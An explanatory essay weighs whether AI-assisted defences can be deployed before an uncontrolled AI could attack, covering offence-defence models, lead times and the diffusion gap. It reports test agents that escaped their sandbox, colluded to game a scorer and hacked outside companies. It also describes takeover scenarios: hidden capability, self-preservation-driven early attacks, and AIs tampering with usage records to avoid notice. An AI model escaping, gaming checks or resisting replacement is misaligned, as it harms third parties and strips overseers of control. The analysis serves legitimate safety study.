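# Can defences against AI-enabled catastrophes be built before an uncontrolled AI could cause them?

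## The question and the argument behind it

An AI system is *misaligned* when its aims differ from the ones its developers or users intended, and *aligned* when they match. Misalignment alone need not be a disaster, because developers can usually retrain a system or switch it off. An *uncontrolled AI* is a misaligned system that its developers can no longer stop or correct. If such a system were capable enough, and its aims gave it a reason to remove people as obstacles, it might attack them through disease, the power grid, nuclear weapons or the information they rely on.

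Much of AI safety research tries to prevent an uncontrolled AI from ever existing. The fallback is to make the world so hard to attack that one uncontrolled AI would not kill everyone. This would require vaccines, repaired software, tougher power grids, nuclear command systems that cannot be fooled, and probably some things that nobody has invented yet. *Defensive AI*, meaning AI that people use to design, build or run protections, would help. A defence is *ready in time* only if people have deployed it widely enough to defeat an attack before an uncontrolled AI could carry out that attack.

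### An exchange in June 2022

The question appeared in roughly this form in June 2022, in the comments under a short post on the forum LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of uncontrolled AI, had just published *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to reason across all fields) would by default kill everyone. A recurring idea in that debate is the *pivotal act*, a single drastic step that whoever first has a powerful AI would take to stop everyone else from building a lethal one.

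The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit replied with *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), in which he distinguishes true jumps in AI capability from very steep slopes that only look like jumps from far away. People who expect a true jump divide AI systems into weak ones, which will not kill anyone but cannot help with alignment, and strong ones, which could help but will kill everyone first. On a slope, there must be systems in between. Kulveit's examples include an AI that slightly outperforms people in some field but is still bad at planning humanity's destruction, and one that tries to deceive its developers but does it badly.

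Such systems would matter for two reasons. First, researchers would probably get more than one try at alignment. Second, they might be able to align a system about as capable as themselves, then use it to help align its successor. Kulveit sketches a developer who keeps testing a large model on a set of deception tasks during training. If progress is continuous, the model does not go from hopeless at deception to unbeatable in one training step, so the developer has a chance to notice and stop. Kulveit warns that none of this amounts to safety, because people could still end up powerless in a world they no longer understood, even if developers aligned each system almost perfectly.

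One commenter doubted that it matters in practice whether AI progress is continuous. An AI that climbed smoothly from a preschooler's level to far beyond any human in 24 hours would be progressing continuously, but people would have no time to take advantage of that. The commenter expected people to waste even two years, but thought thirty would be enough to make a difference. Kulveit replied that a system that learns that fast would have had impressive predecessors, so the world would already look different, and that a developer with quick enough oversight could halt the climb partway. The second answer depends on developers having that oversight and using it, which Kulveit thought more likely if a smaller AI disaster had already frightened people. Another participant pointed out that a misaligned AI might pretend to have levelled off at around human ability until it was well past it.

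The argument then moved from how fast AI progresses to which capability comes first. As a commenter restated Yudkowsky's claim, AI will become able to kill everyone before people using AI become able to perform a pivotal act, even if progress is perfectly smooth.

Kulveit wanted to drop pivotal acts. At present no single AI can kill everyone, and Kulveit guessed that people should try to keep it that way as AI improves, rather than build one that could and trust it to be nice. This would not necessarily mean stopping AI progress, since an economy can grow enormously without any one party owning all of it.

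### The list of hypotheses

A reply in the same thread agreed that everyone should want such a world and asked what would have to be true for it to be possible. It set out a list of hypotheses. Each has the same form: humans with AI assistance can, and in fact will, build a working defence before an uncontrolled AI is powerful enough to make the attack. The attacks are:

1. nanobots, which are hypothetical machines built at the scale of molecules;
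2. tricking, bribing or hacking humanity into all-out nuclear war;
3. plagues;
4. disabling the power grid;
5. various forms of ecological collapse;
6. taking over military hardware;
7. information warfare.

The original list trails off in "etc. etc.", and the open end is part of the argument, since it leaves room for attacks that nobody has thought of. The reply guessed that Kulveit believed all the hypotheses, and gave four reasons to find that unlikely:

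- Some defences may simply be harder to build than the attacks they are meant to stop.
- Some need global coordination, and need people to pay now for protection against threats that are still hypothetical.
- Defenders work within laws, social norms and the limits of what is politically thinkable, and an uncontrolled AI does not.
- Defenders cannot fully trust their own AI, so they will hold back access and powers that an uncontrolled AI would simply take.

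The writer said they had no special expertise and wanted mainly to turn a background assumption into an explicit argument. The piece does this, but it does not estimate how hard any particular defence would be, and each item on the list needs its own evidence.

The reply also qualifies its argument by calling its hypotheses "not perfectly conjunctive". A claim is *conjunctive* when it is true only if each of several separate claims is true. According to the reply, humanity is probably all right if just one of the hypotheses is false, with nanobots as the exception, but two or three could fail together in many ways, and that is the danger. It doesn't explain why humanity would survive a single failure. The likely reasoning is that a long blackout, for example, would kill a great many people but nowhere near everyone. The chance of several defences failing together depends on whether they fail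 independently, and one bad assumption about a trusted AI could defeat several at once.

In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025), an essay they acknowledge writing partly with AI, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin are more pessimistic about single failures. They like the "Swiss cheese" approach, in which several leaky layers of defence together stop what no one layer would. But if an AI can take over by winning in one field, the layers in the other fields do not help. In their hypothetical example, an AI gets out of its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, uses the weapon once and threatens to do it again. The example shows that the answer depends on how many of the listed attacks are decisive by themselves, and the 2022 reply named just one.

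### "Can" and "in fact will"

Each hypothesis uses the phrase "can (and in fact will)", which combines two claims. "Can" concerns science and engineering, specifically whether people with AI help could design, make and install a defence in the time available. "Will" concerns whether anyone will pay for the defence, permit it and switch it on. The first of the four reasons for doubt applies to "can", and the next two apply mostly to "will". The fourth applies to both, because people who do not trust an AI may not let it design a defence or run one.

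Suppose, for example, that a trustworthy AI could find every flaw in the computers that control a country's nuclear arsenal. It would need deep access to those computers, or their source code and schematics. The reply's author could not picture military officers handing over any of these. If they refused, the hypothesis would be false even though the technology worked.

The hopeful side also depends on "will". Kulveit's claim that developers could notice a dangerous climb and halt is about what companies would choose to do in the middle of a race, and the commenter with the two-year scenario thought competition would rule out a pause.

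The hypotheses set the deadline for building defences at the moment when an uncontrolled AI *could* attack, which may come well before one does. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to behave themselves for a long time while their numbers and influence grow, much as rebels wait to rise up until they see a real chance of success. This delay might give defenders extra time, but they could hardly plan on it, since they would not know it was happening and the AI would be getting stronger in the meantime.

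### How bad an outcome counts

People in this debate often say "doom" without specifying which kind. *Varieties of Doom* reports that its writer had sometimes put the probability at 12%, always with the caveat that the word conflated several different ideas. Judging defences requires distinguishing at least three levels of harm. *Extinction* means that nobody survives. *Collapse* means that some people survive but states, industry and supply chains stop working, and recovery is slow or never comes. *Severe but recoverable harm* may include many millions of deaths, but enough institutions remain to rebuild.

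These levels are very far apart. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept a powerful AGI that did its job with a less than even chance of killing over a billion people, because he thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in avoiding near-certain death for everyone. Ordinary public safety standards would never allow that risk. Similarly, a defence that saved nine people in ten from an engineered plague would fail to prevent severe harm, but might well prevent extinction.

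The cost of defence also depends on which level an attacker aims for. The *offence–defence balance* compares what an attack costs with what the defender must spend to stop it. The Course Correct's *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance, Pt. 1* illustrates this with an invented war in which seizing half of a mountainous country costs the invader three times what it costs the defender to resist. Seizing the whole country costs the two sides the same, because the small population has to defend too large an area. A claim that defence is cheaper therefore needs to specify what is being defended, and from what. For an AI bent on extinction, the more ambitious goal could instead favour the defender, since the last few survivors, scattered and alert, may be the hardest to reach.

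The levels are also connected. The United States usually copes with a regional disaster by sending in crews and supplies from unaffected regions. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that an AI-enabled attack could cause crises in many places at once, leaving little or no outside help. Several harms that are recoverable one at a time might therefore add up to collapse. A collapse with the uncontrolled AI still running is worse than one after an earthquake, because the AI can act again.

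Two bad outcomes are hard to place on this scale. The first is that AIs enslave or forcibly contain everyone, which Karnofsky counts as a defeat for humanity, as he does killing everyone. People would be alive but have no say in anything, perhaps permanently. The second is "gradual disempowerment", which Kulveit and several co-authors were arguing by 2025 is the likelier danger. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) summarises it as a steady loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over people's roles. This requires no attack, and vaccines and hardened power grids would do nothing to prevent it. It could happen even if the 2022 hypotheses were all true.

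### Why an uncontrolled AI is not just another attacker

Criminals, terrorists and governments can also use AI to attack, and many of the same defences would work against them. But much of people's protection from one another so far has come from human attackers being vulnerable too. The Course Correct describes a hypothetical state that holds a stock of contagious weapons but never uses them, for fear that the disease would spread to its own people. An AI can't catch a disease, and *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* gives a crude example of the same advantage: an AI that made the air unbreathable would force people into ruinously expensive shelters but hardly endanger itself, provided it no longer needed human workers to keep it running.

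That essay responds to a piece by Maxwell Tabarrok, who found no long-run trend in the share of people who die in wars and took this as evidence that new weapons seldom give attackers a lasting advantage. This may be partly because a state that invents a terrible weapon has to expect its rivals to copy it, and so starts work on a countermeasure. The essay argues that an AI might not face the same pressure, because it might keep its weapons secret or build ones that people could not understand or operate. It might also need the advantage only once, since a temporary lead has been enough to conquer many societies.

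AIs could also far outnumber human conspirators. Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first AI with roughly human abilities could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. The figure comes from a forecasting model and assumes a date of around 2036. An earlier date would make it smaller, but his argument depends only on its rough size. Copies of one system might also cooperate more readily than people do, which could weaken the hope that AIs controlled by many different people would keep each other in check. If the AIs share aims that people do not, and are willing to work together, the defenders' own systems may turn against them. Kulveit's formula, that no *single* AI can kill everyone, does not rule out that a coalition could.

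An uncontrolled AI has weaknesses that a government does not. It runs on hardware that people can unplug, at least until it secures some of its own. Early on, it probably also depends on human labour and has to hide. Barten and Martin add that defenders may have the authorities' cooperation and lawful access to money, staff and communication channels. They also think an AI might strike too early. A model that expects its developers to replace it within months might attack despite a poor chance of winning, because waiting would leave it with none. People would then face a weaker attack first and perhaps learn from it.

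### The hopeful and the doubtful positions

The hopeful position starts from the fact that nobody can make catastrophic technologies safe by the usual method of releasing early versions and fixing what goes wrong. The Course Correct, which is sceptical of the idea overall, sets out the best case for building defences first. Regulating every machine that can make DNA is hard, but a man-made pandemic is much harder to cause where everyone has easy access to vaccines and treatments. Likewise, security staff with the best AI tools can repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls this approach *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, which means speeding up the technologies that protect more than they threaten. His reply to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI takeover, rests on the same hope. If Kulveit's slope is right, people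 would have years of increasingly useful AI to work with before any system could kill everyone. They would need only enough defences to prevent any attack, or combination of attacks, from doing so.

Doubters can agree that AI will speed up vaccine design and software repair, and that progress will be gradual, and still expect the defences to arrive late, because designing a protection often takes less time than manufacturing it, paying for it and persuading people to use it. They also note, as Barten and Martin do, that an attacker needs only one of the many weak points a defender must cover. And the AI that defenders would use to close the gap closely resembles the AI they are defending against.

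Both sides could be right about different items on the list. Someone might reasonably be hopeful about defending against plagues but pessimistic about protecting nuclear command, or think that every defence is feasible but few are likely to be funded. Barten and Martin conclude that the balance is uncertain and expect it to vary by field.

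## How to tell whether a defence will be ready in time

Each hypothesis on the 2022 list compares date A, when an uncontrolled AI could carry out a particular attack, with date D, when people have the matching defence in use at the scale needed to defeat it. Nobody knows either date, so the task is to estimate the probability that D comes before A.

Each attack needs its own estimates of A and D. An AI might be able to black out a power grid years before it could build anything at the scale of molecules, and software fixes take less time to deploy than new factories take to build. D also depends on the level of harm the defence must prevent. Experts disagree widely about A, but D is easier to estimate because much of it is time spent on work that engineers, regulators and builders have done before.

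### Lead time

*Lead time* runs from the decision to build a defence until the defence is in use at the scale needed. It covers research, testing and approval, manufacture, and installation. After that, the defence needs continual upkeep to still work at A, because masks in a stockpile expire and new software brings new flaws.

Suppose a hypothetical defence needs two years of research, one year of approval, and three years of manufacture and installation, for a total of six years. If A is equally likely to be two, five or ten years away, the defence has a one in three chance of being ready in time, because only the ten-year date is late enough. If AI made the research ten times faster, it would take about ten weeks, but the other stages would still take four years, so the total would fall only to 4.2 years. The defence would then also be ready before the five-year date, raising the chance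 to two in three.

If people had started two years earlier, without help from AI, they would now have four years of work left and the same two-in-three chance. Combining the early start with faster research would save no more time, because a programme that began two years ago would already have finished its research. To beat the two-year date as well, people would have to speed up approval, factories and installation, which depend less on ideas and more on regulators, machinery and labour.

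With only three possible dates, the probability changes in jumps. A total of 4.9 years is as good as 4.2, and 5.1 is as bad as six. A more realistic spread of dates would smooth out the jumps, so every month saved would add a little safety.

The example also favours the defenders by keeping A fixed while AI gets better at research. Abilities that help people design a defence probably also help an uncontrolled AI design an attack. If the same progress moved the middle date from five years to four, the 4.2-year defence would arrive too late, and the chance would drop back to one in three. Starting early doesn't have this side effect, but it has its own risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may either lock in measures that don't work by acting too early or leave people exposed by waiting for proof.

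Research was the quick part of developing the drug rentosertib. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to find and design it as a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. At the end of 2019, the company identified the protein that the drug blocks, according to *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026). About 18 months later, it had chosen a molecule to take forward, according to *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026). The chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that from that point on, a drug moves "with the speed of traffic".

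The first patient in Phase 3, the large trial that usually comes before approval, received a dose in September 2026. The trial's lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval to take another three to four years under favourable conditions, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). Proffitt reports that the company expects to enrol the last of 320 patients in November 2028, have first results in December 2029 and receive approval in September 2030. If the company keeps to that schedule, the whole process will have taken nearly eleven years, including a year and a half for the stage that AI shortened.

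Each patient takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks because the trial measures how much lung function people lose in a year, and no computer can shorten that wait. Finding the patients takes over two years. More hospitals and more money could speed that up, and in an emergency governments would probably provide both. Trials of a vaccine against a fast-spreading disease can also be much quicker, since infections show up within weeks, so rentosertib's timeline can't be used to estimate a vaccine's. Rentosertib may also fail in Phase 3 and never be approved, so any estimate of D has to include some probability that the defence will never be ready.

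Military hardware can take longer than medicine. Generous, Cook and Pruet, writing from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, discuss the problem in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025). Builders formally began the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Planners could live with this while defence programmes and science advanced at roughly the same pace, but Generous and colleagues argue that AI lets science advance faster. For example, at the pace of 1994 to 2016, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to predict protein structures as accurately as the AI system AlphaFold did a few years after 2016. An estimate of A based on past trends can therefore be decades too late, and hardware such as a submarine is very unlikely to be finished early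 enough to make up the difference.

### What happens when both sides invest more

How large a defence needs to be depends on the offence–defence balance, which can change as the two sides put in more effort. This matters with AI because either side can add effort by running more copies of a system. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled what happens when attacker and defender increase their investment together. In their models of both ground invasions and the search for software flaws, the attacker gains at first and the defender gains later.

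In the software model, a system contains ten *vulnerabilities*, flaws that an attacker can use. The attacker and defender search separately, and each unit of effort finds one flaw at random. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the ones the defender missed. If there are N flaws and each side finds x of them, the attacker has x(1 − x/N) usable flaws on average. With ten flaws, that average is 0.9 when each side spends one unit of effort. It rises to 2.5 at five units each, the worst point for the defender, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten, because the defender has then found every flaw.

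If a system has a finite number of flaws and defenders can find and fix them all, an attacker could then put in a hundred times as much effort as the defenders and still get nothing. This is encouraging for anyone facing an uncontrolled AI with millions of copies, because they wouldn't need to match its effort.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern, although it can also arise without all of them:

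- A defender who covers a point as fully as possible defeats almost any attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point that fully.
- With less investment, the attacker can out-concentrate the defender at some point and get through.
- The attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds at even one point, and nothing if it fails at all of them.

Missile defence probably never reaches full coverage. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a warship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them because they would get in each other's way. If each interceptor stops its missile nine times in ten and every missile that gets past hits the ship, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and a thousand against a thousand produce a hundred. More spending on both sides therefore always helps the attacker. Swarms of defensive drones might do better, since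 they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe call this far from certain.

They left attacks with pathogens for later work, but their conditions suggest asking whether one defence can stop many diseases. Vaccines that each stop one disease may never cover every disease an AI could design, whereas cleaner indoor air might protect against many airborne ones at once.

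The middle of the curve makes it hard to date a defence. If attackers and defenders get a powerful new search tool at the same time, the defenders may be less safe for a while. D is the date when that period ends, which may be long after they first used the tool. The model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the search. In practice, programmers add code all the time, and even repairs can introduce flaws, as Murphy and Stone (2025) note in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automation would decisively favour defenders only if they could find most of the flaws in their systems and find them faster than new ones appear. Automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders by leaving fewer that only the attacker has found.

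### The defender's head start

Defenders would be safer if they had the new tool before attackers did. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why they will, under certain conditions. As chips and algorithms improve, the cost of a given level of performance falls. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements give the biggest spenders better performance for the same money, so they are likely to discover a dangerous capability first, and others can afford it later. In the meantime, defenders can use the stronger model against attackers who have only weaker ones.

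In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". Many of Toner's proposals for using it, such as stockpiling protective equipment or preparing the people who run critical infrastructure, need no AI. Anthropic tried to use such an interval in April 2026, when it gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

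Researchers usually measure the interval by comparing closed models with *open-weight* ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared their hacking ability and found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026, in a finding listed under *Open-weight models*.

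Some observers are less worried. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* puts the delay at 6 to 18 months and predicts that the best open models will fall further behind in overall ability. Defenders can also have more time than the measured gap suggests, because it starts at a model's public release and a developer can use the model for defence before then.

Even 18 months is short compared with the invented six-year defence. But only the work that remains when the warning comes has to fit inside the head start. A software repair sent over the internet might fit. A vaccine might too, if people had already built and tested the factories and needed only a new recipe. A defence that still needs three years of construction would not. Pilz and colleagues add that in some fields, possibly including biotechnology, attackers may have such a large advantage that a better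 model does not save the defender.

Several things can shorten the head start. A developer may publish the weights of its model, which nobody can undo, or a spy may steal them. Toner warns that somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders can also shorten it themselves when they publish a repair, because the repair reveals where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes into working attacks before users received the update for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Users lose more time if they install updates late. Murphy and Stone cite a government survey in which only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks.

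Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the time between the warning and A. Developers can delay open releases of models with new capabilities, which makes A later for people who depend on those releases. They can also test for dangerous capabilities sooner, so that defenders are warned earlier. A year's delay could be enough to finish a defence that needs another year of work, though neither step would permanently stop the capabilities from spreading.

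All of this concerns attackers who get a capability late, but an uncontrolled AI may be the most advanced model in the world. The attacker would then have the head start. Toner explicitly leaves AI takeover out of the argument and is much less hopeful that adaptation would work there. Defenders would keep their advantage if the escaped AI were an older system, or a modified copy of an open-weight one, and they had a better system that they could trust.

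### Mistakes in estimating D

A working prototype can still be years away from being a usable defence. In the six-year example, the prototype takes two years to develop and the defence is ready four years later. If AI does the research, the prototype takes ten weeks, but the remaining steps still take four years. Faster research therefore means that people will hear about many more promising prototypes, and each one will be weaker evidence that protection is near.

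Average coverage also misleads, because an attacker can choose where to strike. France fortified much of its border with Germany before the Second World War but did not extend this Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Germany's successful invasion exploited the gap. In computer security, Murphy and Stone contrast the large technology companies, which can adopt the latest defences, with "trailing-edge organizations" that rely on old software and have too few security staff. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* says that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. If a region's water supply depends on twenty pumping stations, and the failure of any one would cut it off, then D is the date when the last station is secure.

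Average protection is still sometimes the right measure. An outbreak shrinks once enough people are protected, even if many are not. But against an AI trying to cause human extinction, the best-protected group matters most. A claim that a defence covers 90% of people or machines means little unless we know which of these cases applies.

An attack can change once the defence exists, and forgetting this is the hardest mistake to avoid. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, an Allied deception campaign made the German army spread its forces across many possible landing sites, which let the Allies outnumber the defenders at the beaches they had chosen. An uncontrolled AI could likewise study a defence, much of which may be public, and look for a route that its builders had not considered. Replaying old attacks will not find that route, so testers need to know everything a capable attacker could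 learn about the defence and have real freedom to try to beat it. If they succeed, D moves to the later date when the builders can fix the weakness everywhere it matters.

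## How soon an uncontrolled AI could carry out an attack

To carry out any attack on the 2022 list, an uncontrolled AI would need technical skill, enough computing power and money to keep running, and a way to act in the physical world. Date A for a given attack is the day when a single system has all three. Whether the system attacks then, later or never depends on its aims.

Evidence from 2026, much of it from an accident, shows a good deal about the skill an uncontrolled AI could bring to an attack, something about its resources, and very little about its physical means or motives.

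### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release. The models ran as *agents*, copies that take long series of actions without a person directing each step. Many of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported an intrusion by AI agents but did not know whose they were (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) admitted on 21 July that the agents were its own.

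OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart. But about 1,200 of them used an improvised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt's organisation, Redwood Research, investigated with the evaluation group METR. Hugging Face later reported about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026).

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform, as OpenAI recounts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also took over a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud company. Between 13 and 19 July they returned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July.

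The harm was small, though Hugging Face and OpenAI both had to rebuild systems. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers the public. It later reported that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the hacking test (quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI says the events did not affect its products or its customers' data.

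The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting their answers, the investigators told Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI first thought the agents were after the answers to the test, but they had worked out how to produce an answer to any task within about four hours. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to beat.

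Several test conditions made the attack more likely. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their safeguards, and the monitors that read the models' written reasoning were not running. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents that drove the attack had an extremely large allowance for reasoning, so they kept going long after a run with a smaller allowance would have ended. In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it puts around ChatGPT could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times rarer. It also found that its newer monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

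The incident is therefore useful mainly as evidence of what models can do when nobody is restraining them, which is what matters here, and is poor evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

Other developers have had milder accidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs, out of 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. A setup error had left the tests connected to the internet, though the instructions told the models that everything was simulated. An older model continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins. Anthropic also mentions a separate incident that AISI reported from its own testing of a Claude model.

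### Amodei's warning and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing AI development, partly because of the July incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, as misaligned as OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. The damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. As of December 2026, three to nine months of Amodei's 6 to 12 remain.

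*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), an Axios article, collects replies from security specialists. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify thinks a takeover of the whole internet is nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, says an ordinary botnet costs little to run, but AI agents need a model and expensive computing power. The provider of a commercial model can monitor the agents and cut them off, while running an open-weight model still requires somebody to pay for the computers.

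Dhamani's objection is strong against the words "entire internet" but much weaker against the damage figure. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Axios that agents could have a global effect by compromising a few widely used software suppliers, and that persistent swarms of agents could already do many billions of dollars of damage.

The cost Lee describes limits the number of agents more than the number of hijacked machines, since most of those machines would not need to run a model. And a provider can cut agents off only once it notices them, which took OpenAI a week in July.

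Amodei shows that large-scale cooperation between misaligned agents has already happened, so greater ability alone might make the next incident far worse. He does not show that this ability will arrive in 6 to 12 months. He extrapolates the date from the recent speed of progress and gives no technical account of the takeover. Even if he is right, damage of that size would be severe but recoverable, and far short of extinction.

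### How long agents can work alone

METR measures an AI agent's skill by its *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time the task takes a human. On METR's original tasks, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every four months, a rate that would make it eight times longer in a year. By January 2026, METR already had too few tasks that the newest models could not do (METR, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

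Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models kept improving on tasks that a computer can check, but were weaker on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

Hacking is close to a checkable task, because an intruder finds out at once whether a method has worked. Creating a new disease or running a campaign to deceive generals can't be tested as quickly, so AIs will probably become skilled at hacking well before either of those.

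Agents do worse on real work than benchmarks suggest. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed unaided 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Extrapolating from the November figures suggests that agents would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person a little over two hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such workplace data that the best-known forecasts greatly overstate what agents can do, and that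 the gap is widening.

This helps defenders, but less than it seems to, because an attacker can fail repeatedly, whereas an employer needs an agent to be right nearly every time. If each attempt had a 35% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed 88% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places, and failures can alert the defender. Still, the agents that attacked Hugging Face got in even though most of their actions failed.

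AI progress may also be speeding up. METR studied how much AI is accelerating AI research at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In its September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI gave March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. If progress stayed twice as fast, a capability that seemed four years away at the old pace would be two years away.

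### Computing power and money

Unlike the agents in the July incident, which ran on OpenAI's computers, an AI on its own would have to pay for its computing power. Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, lists the price of Anthropic's strongest public model as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, where a token is a word or part of one. At those prices, an agent that read ten million tokens a day and wrote one million would cost $120 a day. Running 700 such agents would cost $84,000 a day, or about $31 million a year, and running a hundred million would cost $12 billion a day. An AI that had stolen a copy of a model and rented its own hardware might pay much less, but no system that has to buy its computing power could come close to affording armies on the scale that Karnofsky imagined.

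There is little evidence on whether an AI could earn the smaller sum. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model needed a phone number to open an email account and tried several ways to get money for one, but failed. It then found a free email provider that didn't require a number. One failure during a hacking test is weak evidence of what a newer model could earn through fraud or ordinary paid work.

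An AI could avoid the problem by staying inside the company that built it. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, and some used up to $23,000 (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The 700 hypothetical agents would use as much AI as 35 median researchers. A large company might not quickly notice this extra use, particularly if the agents had tampered with its records.

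### Acting in the physical world

An uncontrolled AI could carry out some attacks without a body. Power stations, hospitals and banks all run on software, and an AI that controlled the software could do physical damage through other people's machines. To attack with a disease, it would need a laboratory and probably the help of people it had hired, deceived or threatened.

An AI that wanted to survive after killing everyone would also need robots that could replace worn-out chips and repair power stations. Robots are improving but are nowhere near doing all that work. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 can use robots to unscrew a bottle cap and solve a puzzle cube, and it can do some tasks it wasn't trained to do. PYMNTS reports in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that Google's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.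 But mining, chip-making and power generation involve many thousands of different jobs, and no robot workforce does all of them without people.

### Attacking early or waiting

Nothing in the July incident suggests that the agents aimed to hurt anyone. They attacked an unrelated company for a test score. Some ended their own runs early to help the group, and a few refused to take part. The incident shows that misaligned aims can arise by accident and spread between agents, but an aim that gives an AI a reason to remove people is still hypothetical.

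If an uncontrolled AI did aim to attack, its timing would depend on what it expected to happen to it. Barten and Martin suggest that an AI might attack early because it expects to be replaced. It would then have to use whatever it had at the time, most likely software and a few accounts.

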